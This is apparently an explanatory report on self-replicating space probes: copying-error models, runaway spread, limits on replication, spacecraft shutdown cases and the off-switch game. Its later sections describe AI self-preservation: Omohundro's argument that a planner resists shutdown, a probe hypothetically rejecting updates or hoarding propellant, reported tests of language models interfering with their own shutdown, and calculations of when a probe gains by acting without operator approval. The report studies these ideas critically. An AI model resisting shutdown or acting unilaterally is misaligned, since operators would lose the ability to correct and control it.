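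### Marinko's objections and the replies

Marinko complains that most accounts of self-replicating probes cover the hardest part, mining local material and building a copy, in a single sentence. Readers of the Centauri Dreams website answered several of Marinko's objections, and some of the answers changed Marinko's mind.

**Concentrating ore.** On Earth, industry uses gravity, water and air to separate useful minerals from waste. An asteroid has no atmosphere and almost no gravity, and its fine, electrically charged dust sticks together. Readers suggested spinning the factory to imitate gravity and choosing asteroids that are already mostly iron and nickel. Both would help, but neither would supply the other elements a probe needs. Separation is less of a problem for Ellery's machine, because the Moon has some gravity and magnets can separate ilmenite from other minerals. But the Moon lacks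 the rich ores that flowing water helped create on Earth.

**Furnace linings.** A furnace needs a heat-resistant lining, which must itself be made in a furnace. Readers proposed levitating the metal in a magnetic field and heating it without a container. Marinko accepts this for melting and casting nickel-iron, but notes that the exposed metal would keep radiating heat that a lining would hold in. Levitation also doesn't help with extracting metal from its oxide, which needs hot, reactive material in a closed space. Powder methods avoid melting, but their long furnaces also need linings.

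Ellery's designs offer a possible way to make the first lining without a lined furnace, because focused sunlight can fuse lunar soil into ceramic in the open. A test would have to show that this ceramic could withstand months of hot gas or molten salt. Abelard Lindsey, a reader with industry experience, thought a decade or two of work could solve the lining problem, and Marinko considers that fair.

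**Insulation.** Nearly all wire insulation on Earth is plastic made from oil. Marinko originally treated carbon as scarce in space, but withdrew this when Adam Crowl, another reader, pointed out that some meteorites are 3 to 5 percent organic material. Separating that material from the rest of the rock is still difficult. Ellery's silicone reduces the carbon needed but requires several more chemical steps and the imported salt.

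**Semiconductors.** Nobody in the exchange had a good way to make chips, and Marinko and Lindsey agreed that this was the hardest problem. Vacuum tubes avoid it only if a machine with far less computing power can still run the factory. Borgue and Hein's approach of carrying the chips is more practical for a limited number of copies, because chips are light enough for a probe to carry many.

**Ageing.** Marinko notes that a slow interstellar voyage might take tens of thousands of years, far longer than the Voyagers have lasted. Encasing the probe in ice to block radiation, as one reader proposed, wouldn't stop solder from slowly changing or tin from growing thin whiskers that can short-circuit electronics. Ageing is a much smaller problem for a factory on the Moon, which would arrive in days and could receive replacements.

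Two readers objected more broadly that life already copies itself from raw materials. Marinko replies that living things tolerate errors, lose most of their offspring and have had billions of years to improve. A probe has to make precise parts on a schedule. The reply is persuasive about the difficulty, but the readers are right that nothing in physics rules out complete closure, and Marinko agrees. A design that accepted more errors to make copying easier would have to handle the effects of those errors building up.

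Alex Tolley, another reader, suggested a factory ship that travels from star to star and builds probes that cannot copy themselves. Marinko likes the idea but says Tolley is conceding the main point, since the ship would carry the parts it could not make and stop when they ran out. He is right, but that limit may not matter to a mission that needs only 100 probes.

Randy Chung gave the most direct answer to Marinko, proposing that a probe start with crude tools and use them to make better ones, as people did. A factory that grew by 1 percent a day would double in about 70 days. Marinko considers this proposal the strongest form of the optimistic case and compares it to Ellery's. The reply is that a factory with 99 percent closure still stops when it runs out of the last 1 percent, and that early toolmakers had a whole planet of concentrated ores, water and air. Marinko says nobody has worked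 out what each stage would require, but does not claim that the staged approach is impossible.

Ellery has done part of that work by listing materials, reactions and temperatures. The 2016 paper does not give the mass or lifetime of the equipment for each step, and those figures would determine whether the machine could copy itself before it wore out. Marinko has begun a paper study called Project Hephaistos to calculate them for an imaginary probe. The study will list every problem it sets aside and every part the probe cannot make, with the part's mass.

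### What partial closure would do for repair

Ellery argues that a machine able to copy itself could also repair itself, because a machine that can make all its parts can make any one of them. This accounts for the supply of parts, but repair also involves finding the fault and reaching it, problems that Grant described for Daedalus. A factory building a copy can instead assemble the parts in a clear workspace and in a convenient order.

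Partial closure would also leave out many of the parts that fail. Borgue and Hein suggest that their printer could repair other parts of the probe, and it might replace a cracked bracket or a worn joint. But the memory chip that failed on Voyager 1, STEREO-B's gyroscope and the regulator that probably failed in JunoCam would all be vitamins, which the printer could not make. For a probe that only has to keep itself working, a few kilograms of well-chosen spares could be more useful than the ability to print most of its mass.

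## Models of copying errors and uncontrolled spread

On Earth, inspectors can reject a faulty probe before launch. Probes that build each other light-years away would have to detect their own faults, and any they missed could pass to their descendants. A fault could be in the blueprint, such as a stored 0 that has become a 1, or in the parts. A probe with a perfect blueprint might still make a slightly bent drill, which would make worse parts for the next probe.

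No physical population of self-replicating probes exists, so nobody knows how often copying errors or uncontrolled spread would occur. The evidence consists of equations, computer simulations and comparisons with living cells.

### The error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately a molecule must copy itself for its information to last. The same reasoning applies to a blueprint. Suppose it has $L$ bits and the copying process gets each one wrong with probability $u$. The chance of a perfect copy is

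$$Q = (1-u)^L \approx e^{-uL}$$

Suppose also that the original design makes $\sigma$ copies in the time that a faulty version makes one. The original keeps its place in the population only if $\sigma Q > 1$, which means

$$uL < \ln \sigma$$

If the original copies itself twice as fast as its mutants, it can tolerate about 0.7 errors per copy. Beyond this *error threshold*, mutants appear faster than the original can outbreed them, and the original design disappears, although some mutants may keep copying themselves. A longer blueprint therefore needs more accurate copying. Only bits that affect the probe count towards $L$, since an error in an unused file does no harm.

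Software experiments show a similar effect. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes neural networks that copy their own weights, the numbers that determine what a network does. The experiment ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The networks lost their ability to copy themselves faster at higher rates, and most populations died out at the highest rate. Selection also favoured lower mutation rates, including zero, at which a population copied itself perfectly but could no longer adapt. The networks did not have to manufacture parts, so the experiment tests only errors in information.

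### Kowald's deteriorating probes

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, looks at errors in a probe's parts. The idea comes from ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins and are partly made of protein themselves. Inaccurate ribosomes could therefore make even less accurate ones until the cell could no longer make working proteins. Biologists modelled this in the 1970s and found that ribosomes below a critical accuracy get worse until they fail, which is called an error catastrophe. Above that accuracy, where living cells normally operate, the error rate settles at a steady level.

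A probe's tools also make the next generation of tools, and cutting, weighing and welding are never exact. Kowald points out that such errors can build up "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. A toy model illustrates the effect:

$$S(n) = q^n \qquad\qquad T(n) = \frac{k}{S(n) - S_d}$$

Here $S(n)$ is how well a probe of generation $n$ works, $q$ is the fraction of function that survives each copying, and $T(n)$ is the time copying takes. Copying stops when $S$ falls to $S_d$, and $k$ sets the overall speed.

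Kowald assumes that each generation loses 5 percent of its function ($q = 0.95$) and that copying stops when function falls to 10 percent ($S_d = 0.1$). Copying takes 500 years at first, which makes $k$ 425. The stars are 5 light-years apart, and the probes travel at 1 percent of the speed of light. They cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take 114,000. The 44th generation is the last and takes about 91,000 years to build. The expansion stops just short of 225 light-years, a distance that error-free probes would cover in 45,000 years.

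### What the result depends on

The equation for $S(n)$ makes collapse certain for any $q$ below 1, so it leaves out the stable outcome that cells achieve. A slightly different model includes both outcomes. Suppose each probe inherits a fraction $a$ of its parent's loss of function $D_n$ and adds a new loss $b$:

$$D_{n+1} = aD_n + b$$

If $b$ is 5 percentage points and $a$ is 0.5, the loss settles at 10 percent and copying can continue indefinitely. If $a$ is 1, the loss grows by 5 points with each generation and reaches 90 percent after 18. The outcome depends on whether a new probe corrects some of its parent's defects or inherits them all.

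Kowald accepts that designers could build a probe that avoids error catastrophe, but argues that they would not want to. Their lives and resources are finite, so they would want results soon. Even without errors, a probe would take 40,000 years to reach stars 200 light-years away, while Kowald assumes that even beings who had abolished ageing would live a few thousand years at most. Designers would therefore choose the accuracy that made copying fast. A probe cannot finish a copy if accuracy is too low, but very high accuracy requires it to spend time on inspection, reject more parts and use more equipment. Kowald concludes that the best compromise always lies below the critical accuracy.

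That conclusion is the weakest step in the argument. Replication is plausibly fastest at some intermediate accuracy, but Kowald sketches the curve without calculating it and does not show that the fastest point lies below the critical accuracy. If early inspection saved the probe from assembling bad parts and starting again, the fastest design might also be stable.

The argument is also meant to explain why we see no alien probes, but this works only if every civilisation makes the same choice. Finite lives and budgets do not guarantee that, and one civilisation that preferred accuracy could fill the Galaxy with probes. The argument is easier to defend as a warning to engineers, because a hurried design team could easily build a probe that worked well for three generations and badly after thirty.

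### Error-correcting codes and Ellery's 23 generations

Ellery (2024), whose lunar machine the previous section described, argues in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* that designers can prevent harmful mutations with error-correcting codes, because spreading through the Galaxy requires accurate copying over only 23 generations. These codes add extra bits to a message so that a computer can find and correct errors. Spacecraft already use them for memory and radio links.

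Simple repetition shows how powerful this can be. Take a blueprint of $10^{12}$ bits and an error rate of $10^{-9}$ per bit, which Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, describe as routinely achievable in space systems. Without correction, each new blueprint gains

$$10^{12} \times 10^{-9} = 1{,}000 \text{ errors}$$

Now suppose the probe makes three independent copies and takes a majority vote on each bit. The vote is wrong only if at least two copies have the same bit wrong, which has a probability of about $3 \times (10^{-9})^2$. The expected number of errors is then

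$$10^{12} \times 3 \times 10^{-18} = 3 \times 10^{-6}$$

or about three in a million per generation. That is far below the error threshold, but a population of 400 billion probes, roughly one for every star in the Galaxy, would still contain more than a million errors. Ellery and Eiben suggest five copies, which would reduce the expected number in the whole population to about 0.004 per generation.

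The vote is reliable only if errors occur independently in the three copies. If one error in a thousand affected the same bit in all three, perhaps because of a fault in the copying equipment, each generation would still gain about one error.

Extra copies also take up space. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) gives a density of 2.5 million bits per cubic metre for a read-only form of magnetic core memory. At that density, one copy of this blueprint would fill 400,000 cubic metres, though imported memory chips would take up far less space.

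The figure of 23 generations is much less certain than the mathematics of the codes. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* gives a similar figure of 24. It assumes that every probe makes two copies in each generation and keeps working, so the population triples each time and reaches 424 billion. This calculation doesn't account for whether the probes can reach the stars. In the same paper, each trip lasts 100 years at 10 percent of light speed and covers about 10 light-years. Twenty-four trips would cover about 240 light-years, but the Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across.

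The count also requires the first probe to make 48 copies. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, expect a replicator to wear out or be damaged after a finite number of copies. If each probe stopped after two copies, the probes would need about 39 generations to reach the same population.

*Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes, and its implications for the Fermi paradox* (Barlow, 2012) estimates about 1,000 generations for probes that can travel 100 light-years at a time. The table shows how the number of generations affects both kinds of error. The last column uses the model in which copying stops when function falls to 10 percent of its original level.

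| Basis for the number of generations | Generations | Expected blueprint errors in one line, with three-way voting | Largest loss of function per generation the line could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough probes for every star, ignoring distance | 24 | 0.00007 | 9% |
| Trips of 100 light-years | 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.23% |
| Trips of 10 light-years | 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.023% |
| Trips of 5 light-years | 20,000 | 0.06 | 0.012% |

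Error correction can therefore protect the blueprint even over 20,000 generations, as long as the errors are independent. The parts are much more sensitive to the number of generations. If 24 generations were enough to fill the Galaxy, Kowald's probes could do it without correcting anything and would still have 29 percent of their function at the end.

### Worn tools and faulty measuring instruments

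If a probe's gauge is 0.1 percent out, the probe will make a 10-millimetre shaft the wrong width, and checking the shaft with the same gauge will not reveal the mistake. Majority voting will not reveal it either, because it can confirm only what the width should be. If the probe uses this gauge to calibrate its offspring's instruments, it passes the error on.

If each generation of probes made parts 0.1 percent larger than the last, the parts would be 2.4 percent too large after 24 generations and 2.7 times their intended size after 1,000. If the direction of each error were random, many errors would cancel, but the typical error after 1,000 generations would still be about 3 percent. Three gauges would help only if their errors differed, and gauges made on the same worn machine would probably share some errors.

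Each generation would do better to calibrate its instruments against a natural standard, such as the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, so that it starts with only its own measurement error. Tools can also make parts more accurate than themselves. For example, machinists can make flat plates without a flat original by rubbing three plates against each other in turn.

Tools need not get worse with each generation, but somebody has to design accurate measuring instruments and show that a probe can make them. Marinko lists sensors and precision bearings among the hardest parts to copy, and these instruments are likely to need both. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, says that an intact blueprint eliminates error catastrophe, but this does not answer Kowald's point about parts. Ellery adds that precision measurement and calibration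 may keep manufacturing accurate, but does not work out how.

### Tipler against Sagan and Newman

If probes could copy themselves accurately enough to keep replicating, people would also need a way to stop them. The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1980 that a single civilisation could fill the Galaxy with self-replicating probes in a small fraction of the Galaxy's age. Because we see none here, he concluded that no other such civilisation exists. His argument is a strong version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have found no sign of extraterrestrial intelligence.

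Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that a wise civilisation would not build self-replicating probes, because a mutated line might attack its makers or keep copying itself until it had used up the Galaxy's matter. Ellery puts the result of such copying at about $10^{47}$ probes after 150 generations.

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, defends Tipler, who accepted the danger but thought designers could prevent mutants from reproducing. Wiley suggests that a checksum, a number calculated from the blueprint, might be enough. A new probe would not start if its blueprint gave a different number. This would catch most random changes in the bits, unless the same fault also disabled the check.

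Wiley also compares probe replication with human cell division. Exploring the Galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime. Wiley concludes that the risk of a runaway line of probes would be about 1/100,000 of one person's lifetime risk of cancer, and probably much lower with good engineering. If the lifetime risk of cancer is 40 percent, 1/100,000 of it is about 4 in a million.

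This estimate assumes that copying a probe is at least as safe as dividing a cell. Natural selection has improved cells' defences over billions of years, and the body's immune system can destroy some of the cells that escape control. A probe's designers could test a few generations at most, and there might be nothing nearby to stop a probe that escaped control.

Tipler also disagrees with Sagan and Newman about whether anyone would build the probes. His argument is better, because restraint explains the absence of probes only if every civilisation shows it. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, adds that a few individuals in one civilisation might be enough to break a ban. But even if Sagan and Newman are wrong about what civilisations would do, the probes could still be as dangerous as they claimed.

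### Barlow's directed probes

Barlow proposes a middle course in which probes copy themselves under direction from Earth. The first probes would go to 10 to 100 stars within about 20 light-years. Each would build a factory and send out more probes, and each colony would report to the colony that founded it and receive instructions from it. The probes would travel at 1 percent of light speed and spend 1,000 years in each system before sending out the next generation. With trips of 100 light-years, they would spread across the whole Galaxy in about 10 million years.

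Every 100 years, the nearest colonies would send Earth a message asking whether to continue. If they received no positive reply for 1,000 years, they would end the project and send an order through the network to build no more replicating probes. Once the probes had explored about a million systems, the factories could send mostly probes that could not copy themselves, which would reduce the number of full replications by a factor of about 1,000. This is probably the scheme's most useful safety measure, because a software error alone cannot turn a probe without manufacturing equipment into a runaway replicator.

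Barlow assumes that the colonies stay in contact and obey orders. Even then, an order to stop would take more than 50,000 years to reach colonies 50,000 light-years away. Each generation takes about 11,000 years, so the probes there could produce four more generations before the order arrived.

### Probes that prey on other probes

A probe could obtain refined metal by taking another probe apart. In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutants might do this and so keep the number of probes down. Forgan tested the idea with equations that biologists use for predators and prey. At one star, ignoring travel to and from others, they are

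$$\frac{dR}{dt} = b_R R\left(1 - \frac{R}{K}\right) - d_R RP \qquad\qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = b_P RP - d_P P$$

$R$ is the number of ordinary probes, the prey, and $P$ is the number of predators. The $b$ terms set how fast each group multiplies, and the $d$ terms set how fast it dies. $K$ is the number of prey that local resources could support. Forgan linked 500 simulated stars, and probes travelled between neighbours.

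When the populations at a star stop changing, the number of prey is $R = d_P/b_P$, which is 1,000 in Forgan's main example. Resources could support 20,000, so predators reduce the prey by 95 percent but still leave many at every star. In other runs, the populations rose and fell without settling. Forgan concludes that predators would not reduce the population enough to explain why we see no probes.

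Forgan includes predators from the start and assumes that they can live only on other probes. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, object that a mutant would probably still be able to mine asteroids. When they add this ability to the equations, the predators multiply even without prey, drive the original probes to extinction and continue to spread exponentially. A single mutation is enough to cause this.

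But Chen and colleagues leave out travel between stars. Wiley argues that predators would struggle to catch prey already moving outwards at full speed, because the predators would also have to stop and copy themselves. The original probes might then survive at the edge of the expansion while mutants took over behind them. Testing this would require a model that combined Forgan's network of stars with predators that can mine.

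None of these models calculates how likely a predator is to arise. Most random changes to a complex machine break it, which supports Ellery's view that mutants would usually fail. But a probe that can already mine metal might become a predator through a single change, the loss of its rule against mining other probes.

### Proposed limits on copying

Ellery's generation counter imitates telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that get shorter as cells divide. The probe would carry a row of blank memory cells, one for each generation allowed, and physically remove one before making a copy. With two copies per probe in each generation, 13 generations would give about 1.6 million probes.

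The counter is on board, so it works without a message from Earth, but if it fails, people may not learn of the failure for years. A line of probes could keep copying past its limit if the counter jammed, or if a change to the blueprint gave new probes a longer row of cells. If one copy in a million had a broken counter but otherwise worked, a population of 1.6 million would probably include one or two such probes, and only they would still be copying after the rest had stopped. Ellery also notes that making two copies per generation requires a second counter, and that if this one fails, copying could run out of control, much as it does in cancer.

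Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested a related limit on small programs that interact in a simulated "soup". Capping the depth and width of the programs' family tree stopped self-replicators from taking over, though they still appeared. The experimenters imposed the cap from outside the soup, whereas a probe would have to enforce its own cap using hardware that might be faulty.

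People could also withhold vitamins, the parts and materials that a machine cannot make for itself. Besides the salt from Earth, Ellery and Eiben propose controlling the supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium through a central depot on the Moon. A machine could escape this control if a design change let it use a local substitute. It could also take the missing parts from other machines, so a shortage might make predation more rewarding. People could stop supplies to the Moon quickly because shipments take days, but a shipment to another star would take decades or centuries, and nobody could recall what had already arrived. Ellery accepts that this method would not work for interstellar probes.

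Another option is to leave the blueprint out of the probe and send it by radio when people want the probe to copy itself. This control fails if the probe keeps the blueprint after using it, or if a nearby probe shares its own copy. Sending $10^{12}$ bits at the 1,896 bits per second of Cassini's improved safe mode would take almost 17 years, plus the signal's travel time. Such a long transmission would encourage designers to let probes store the blueprint, which would remove the control. Barlow warns that accepting updates would also make colonies more vulnerable to mutations and computer viruses. An error in a broadcast could reach many probes at once, and the correction would arrive years later.

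The strictest rule would require permission from Earth for each copy. The probe would have to treat silence as refusal, and a fault that made it treat silence as permission or accept a false reply would remove the limit. A colony 100 light-years from Earth would wait 200 years for an answer, which is tolerable if it takes 1,000 years to prepare the next generation. At 50,000 light-years, the wait would be 100,000 years, and people on Earth would base their decision on a report 50,000 years old. A neighbouring colony could answer sooner, but if it had mutated, it might approve every request.

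Chen and colleagues advise against a further safeguard, a "kill" code that stops a probe from gathering resources once it has changed too much to recognise the original probes as its own kind. Linking recognition to resource gathering makes it more likely that one mutation will damage both, which might produce a predator that could not mine and fed only on the original probes. Because they want the probes to keep spreading, Chen and colleagues would prefer mutants that replaced the originals and continued to multiply. That outcome would be worse for people who wanted to contain the probes.

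Because probes inherit broken limits, combining several limits gives less protection than it would if they all had to break at once. Suppose a probe has two independent limits, each with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking whenever a probe makes a copy. Both would break during the same copy only once in $10^{12}$ copies, so making 400 billion copies would produce an average of 0.4 uncontrolled probes. But one limit could break early in a line and the other many generations later. After 20 generations, each limit would have had 20 chances to break, and about 4 in every 10 billion probes would have lost both. A population of 400 billion would then include about 160 probes with neither limit.

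## When self-preservation conflicts with shutdown or disposal

People sometimes need to stop a probe that still works, not just limit its copying. NASA has deliberately destroyed two working orbiters, and before retiring other spacecraft, operators had to disable the protections that had kept those spacecraft running. None of these spacecraft could reason about its own survival, but a probe with that ability might have a reason to prevent its shutdown.

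### Destroying a probe that still works

On 21 September 2003, NASA's Galileo orbiter disintegrated in Jupiter's atmosphere, where its operators had sent it. It had almost run out of propellant. NASA's *Galileo End of Mission Status* explains that without propellant the orbiter could not have pointed its antenna at Earth or changed its path, and that NASA wanted to rule out a collision with the moon Europa. Europa probably has an ocean under its ice, so it might harbour life.

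NASA destroyed Cassini in Saturn's atmosphere on 15 September 2017 for the same reason. According to NASA's end-of-mission press kit, *Cassini* (2017), the spacecraft had used all but 28 of its 2,978 kilograms of propellant. It was unlikely to hit the moons Enceladus or Titan, but it might have carried microbes from Earth, and experiments on the International Space Station had shown that some microbes can survive for years in space.

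Operators must dispose of a probe while it can still steer and receive commands, which usually means giving up some science. Cassini's generators still supplied 633 watts, and eight of its 12 instruments were due to collect data during the final plunge into Saturn. A planner designed only to maximize science might therefore have kept Cassini flying.

Suppose a probe could collect 5 more points of science by staying in orbit, but with a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating a moon, which people would count as a loss of 100,000 points. The expected loss is 100 points, so people would give up the 5 points to avoid it. A planner scored only on science would ignore the risk of contamination and keep the probe in orbit.

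Designers could add contamination to the score, but they might not know before launch which places need protection. Galileo found the evidence for Europa's ocean. When Cassini launched, scientists presumed Enceladus was too small to keep liquid water beneath its surface, but Cassini later found an ocean there. These discoveries were much of the reason operators destroyed both spacecraft, so the operators needed to be able to change the plans after launch.

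NASA expected Cassini's fault protection to keep trying to stabilise it for a few seconds after its thrusters could no longer hold it steady. This could not prevent the spacecraft's disposal, because the force of Saturn's atmosphere was much greater than that of the thrusters. But when operators retire a spacecraft by switching it off, its protective responses can reverse the shutdown.

### Switching off a spacecraft that restarts itself

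A retired spacecraft that keeps transmitting can interfere with others. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio use, therefore requires spacecraft to have devices for "immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand" (*Space services*). In *Cessation of emissions* (2003), the ITU warned that designers might not be following this rule systematically.

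*Cessation of emissions*, a rule in the United States' Code of Federal Regulations, is broader. It allows a limited battery life or a timer to end transmissions, as well as a command from the ground. A timer or limited battery can silence a spacecraft that still transmits but no longer responds to commands.

Rosetta, a European Space Agency (ESA) probe that orbited a comet, had no built-in way to keep its transmitter off permanently. Before it descended to the comet's surface in September 2016, engineers changed its software so that safe mode would end in a shutdown. According to Tiago Francisco, an operations engineer on the mission, they expected the impact to disturb the probe's pointing and trigger safe mode. The software would then follow a branch meant for ground tests, which left the transmitter and pointing equipment off.

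With this change, an ordinary protective response would shut the probe down for good, so the engineers activated it in stages. At first, the probe would shut down only after 15 restarts in a row. Three hours before the expected impact, the engineers set it to shut down whenever it entered safe mode.

Rosetta's signal disappeared at touchdown. ESA's *Rosetta's last words* attributes this mainly to the antenna turning away from Earth, and concludes from the lack of any later signal that the shutdown probably worked. But a transmitter that was still on could also have gone undetected if its antenna was pointing away from Earth.

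Operators of NASA's Kepler space telescope also disabled safety modes that might have turned equipment back on, according to NASA's *Kepler telescope bids goodnight with final commands*. Gaia, an ESA spacecraft that mapped nearly two billion stars and other objects, took more work because it had several backup systems designed to let it always restart after a fault. ESA's *Farewell, Gaia! Spacecraft operations come to an end* (2025) describes how the team moved it into a retirement orbit, turned off its equipment piece by piece and deliberately corrupted its software. They left the radio and central computer until last because they needed both to disable everything else. If they had not disabled the spacecraft, it might have started transmitting again whenever sunlight reached its solar panels.

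Tiago Nogueira, one of Gaia's operators, said figuratively that "spacecraft really don't want to be switched off". Fixed rules that restart a spacecraft after every interruption will also restart it after a shutdown by its operators, unless they can signal that the shutdown is intentional.

### Galaxy 15

Galaxy 15 is an example of a spacecraft that its operators could not shut down. Intelsat operated this television satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite appears to stay fixed in the sky. On 5 April 2010 it stopped responding to commands, but it kept its antennas pointed at Earth and its solar panels at the Sun. Because operators could no longer correct its orbit, it drifted east past other satellites. *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident* (Weeden, 2011) compares the satellite to an open microphone because it could rebroadcast any signal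 it received in its frequency band.

According to The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* (2010), Intelsat sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands to make the satellite move or turn off its communications equipment, but none worked. It then tried to overload the power system and force a shutdown with a stronger signal, which also failed.

The first satellite in Galaxy 15's path was AMC-11, which distributed cable television channels across the United States. AMC-11's owner, SES, planned to bring in a second satellite and switch traffic between the two as Galaxy 15 passed. Weeden counts 15 manoeuvres by other satellites between May and December. On 6 December, interference from Galaxy 15 briefly interrupted satellite data to the US National Weather Service. The harm was small only because several companies, some of them competitors, spent months working to prevent it.

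Engineers expected Galaxy 15 to lose power eventually. The spinning wheels that controlled its orientation were gradually storing momentum, and once they reached their limit, the satellite would be unable to face the Sun. Intelsat estimated that this would happen in the summer, but it took until December. Intelsat reported in NASA Watch's *Galaxy 15 Status Update* (2010) that the battery drained completely on 23 December and the command unit reset, as designed. Soon afterwards the satellite accepted commands again.

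Galaxy 15 had to lose power to recover, but its own pointing system prevented this for more than eight months. The satellite had no goals and did not reason about shutdown. Distance was not the problem either, since a command takes about an eighth of a second to reach geostationary orbit.

Clark (2011), in *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie*, reports that investigators blamed static electricity for disrupting the software on an Intelsat satellite. Intelsat sent the satellite new software that would turn off its communications equipment after 21 days without commands. *Software Glitch Blamed for Turning Satellite Into Space Zombie* adds that only specific commands would count.

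Intelsat lost control of Galaxy 15 again in August 2022. It regained command on 14 August but lost it the next day. Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm* (2022) quotes the company telling US regulators that the equipment would shut off automatically if no command arrived by 31 August, 21 days after the first failure. Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down* (2022) reports that the equipment did shut itself off, whereas Via Satellite (2022) reports that Intelsat's engineers shut it down. Seradata's account fits better with the loss of the command link.

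The transmissions stopped in either case, which greatly reduced the risk of interference. But the satellite kept drifting towards other satellites' positions, because turning off a transmitter does not change a satellite's course. For the same reason, such a timer on Galileo would not have protected Europa from a collision.

### Omohundro's argument

A machine that plans could prevent its own shutdown in ways nobody programmed. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that advanced AI systems with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. If someone turns it off, it will play no more games, so it will rate actions that lead to its shutdown very poorly and try to avoid them.

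The same reasoning gives the robot other intermediate aims. It would try to keep its goal unchanged, because a future version with a different goal might stop playing chess. It would also seek more energy and computing power, and might copy itself to other machines. A space probe could similarly reject a software update that changed its mission, or save propellant that operators wanted it to use for disposal.

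Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, and that AI systems need not have one. This is a good reply to the assumption that intelligence brings a fear of death, but it does not answer Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would protect itself only so that it could play more chess.

A better objection is that many capable programs cannot represent their own shutdown. An ordinary chess program searches only through moves on the board, so its search never includes someone unplugging the computer. Remote Agent, on Deep Space 1, reasoned about valves, engines and schedules, but not about the command operators could use to disable it. Omohundro limits the claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems without specifying how powerful a system must be.

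Omohundro also relies on a result from economics, which shows that a system can avoid wasting resources through inconsistent preferences only if it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. For example, a system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever. But the result places very little restriction on which outcomes score highly. A probe that gave its highest score to obeying a shutdown command could be perfectly consistent. The reason to survive therefore comes from goals such as "collect as many observations as possible", rather than from consistency alone.

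Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical blog post from Utrecht University, describes the danger in Omohundro's paper as goals that always justify the means. Designers could try to avoid this by limiting the means a system may use. Omohundro accepts that this could work in principle, since he writes that the drives will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The two disagree mostly about how hard that is. Omohundro expects a capable system to treat a barrier as one more problem to solve, so a rule against disabling one switch might only lead it to find another way to stay on.

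A planner would have much more reason to avoid shutdown on a lone probe than on one in a swarm. Losing a lone probe ends the mission, while losing one of the 90 probes in the earlier example lowers the chance of at least one success by only about 0.05 percentage points. A distant lone probe is also the hardest to correct.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, complains that very smart people still dispute such a simple point. The point is simple for the chess robot, but other useful machines may not resemble that robot.

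In tests from 2025 onwards, including work by Palisade Research, some language models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task, in some cases after being explicitly told to allow it. These results give Omohundro's concern some empirical support, but they are weak evidence about today's flight software, which follows rules and models that engineers wrote for one spacecraft and did not learn its behaviour from human text. They would matter more for a future probe that used a language model to plan its actions.

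### Why uncertainty can make a machine defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses a machine that is designed to satisfy a person's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The machine can take a proposed action at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait for them to let it proceed or switch it off.

Call the action's value to the person $U$. Switching off is worth zero. A person who knows $U$ will allow the action if $U$ is positive and stop it if $U$ is negative, so waiting gives the machine the better result in each case:

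$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U], 0)$$

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the best the machine can do alone. The two are equal if the machine is certain whether the action is good or bad. Otherwise waiting is better, and the machine has a reason to keep the off switch working.

Suppose a probe could fire its engine to reach a new target. The manoeuvre is worth +10 with probability 0.8. With probability 0.2 it is worth −20, because it would put a moon at risk that people have decided to protect. If the probe acts alone, the expected value is

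$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 4$$

If it defers to a perfectly informed operator, the operator stops the bad manoeuvre and the expected value is

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$$

The operator's judgement is therefore worth 4 points to the probe. If waiting costs more than that, the probe does better by acting alone.

Distance weakens the reason to defer because the probe must wait longer for a reply. If the probe loses half a point for every hour it waits, the eight-hour round trip from Neptune uses up the whole four-point advantage of deferring. At Voyager 1's distance, the probe would lose 24 points during the 48-hour round trip. But if the opportunity fades more slowly, at a twentieth of a point an hour, the probe loses only 2.4 points in 48 hours and should still ask. So a distant probe may have good reason to act alone during a flyby but little reason to during quiet cruise.

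A long wait does not always favour action either. If the chance of the bad outcome were 0.4, acting alone would be worth −2, so a probe that could not wait should do nothing.

Operators can also make mistakes, especially if their data is hours or days old. If they judge the manoeuvre correctly with probability $p$, whether it is good or bad, deferring is worth $12p - 4$.

| Chance that operators judge correctly | Value of deferring | Waiting cost above which acting alone is better |
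|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 4 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| 67% | 4 | 0 |

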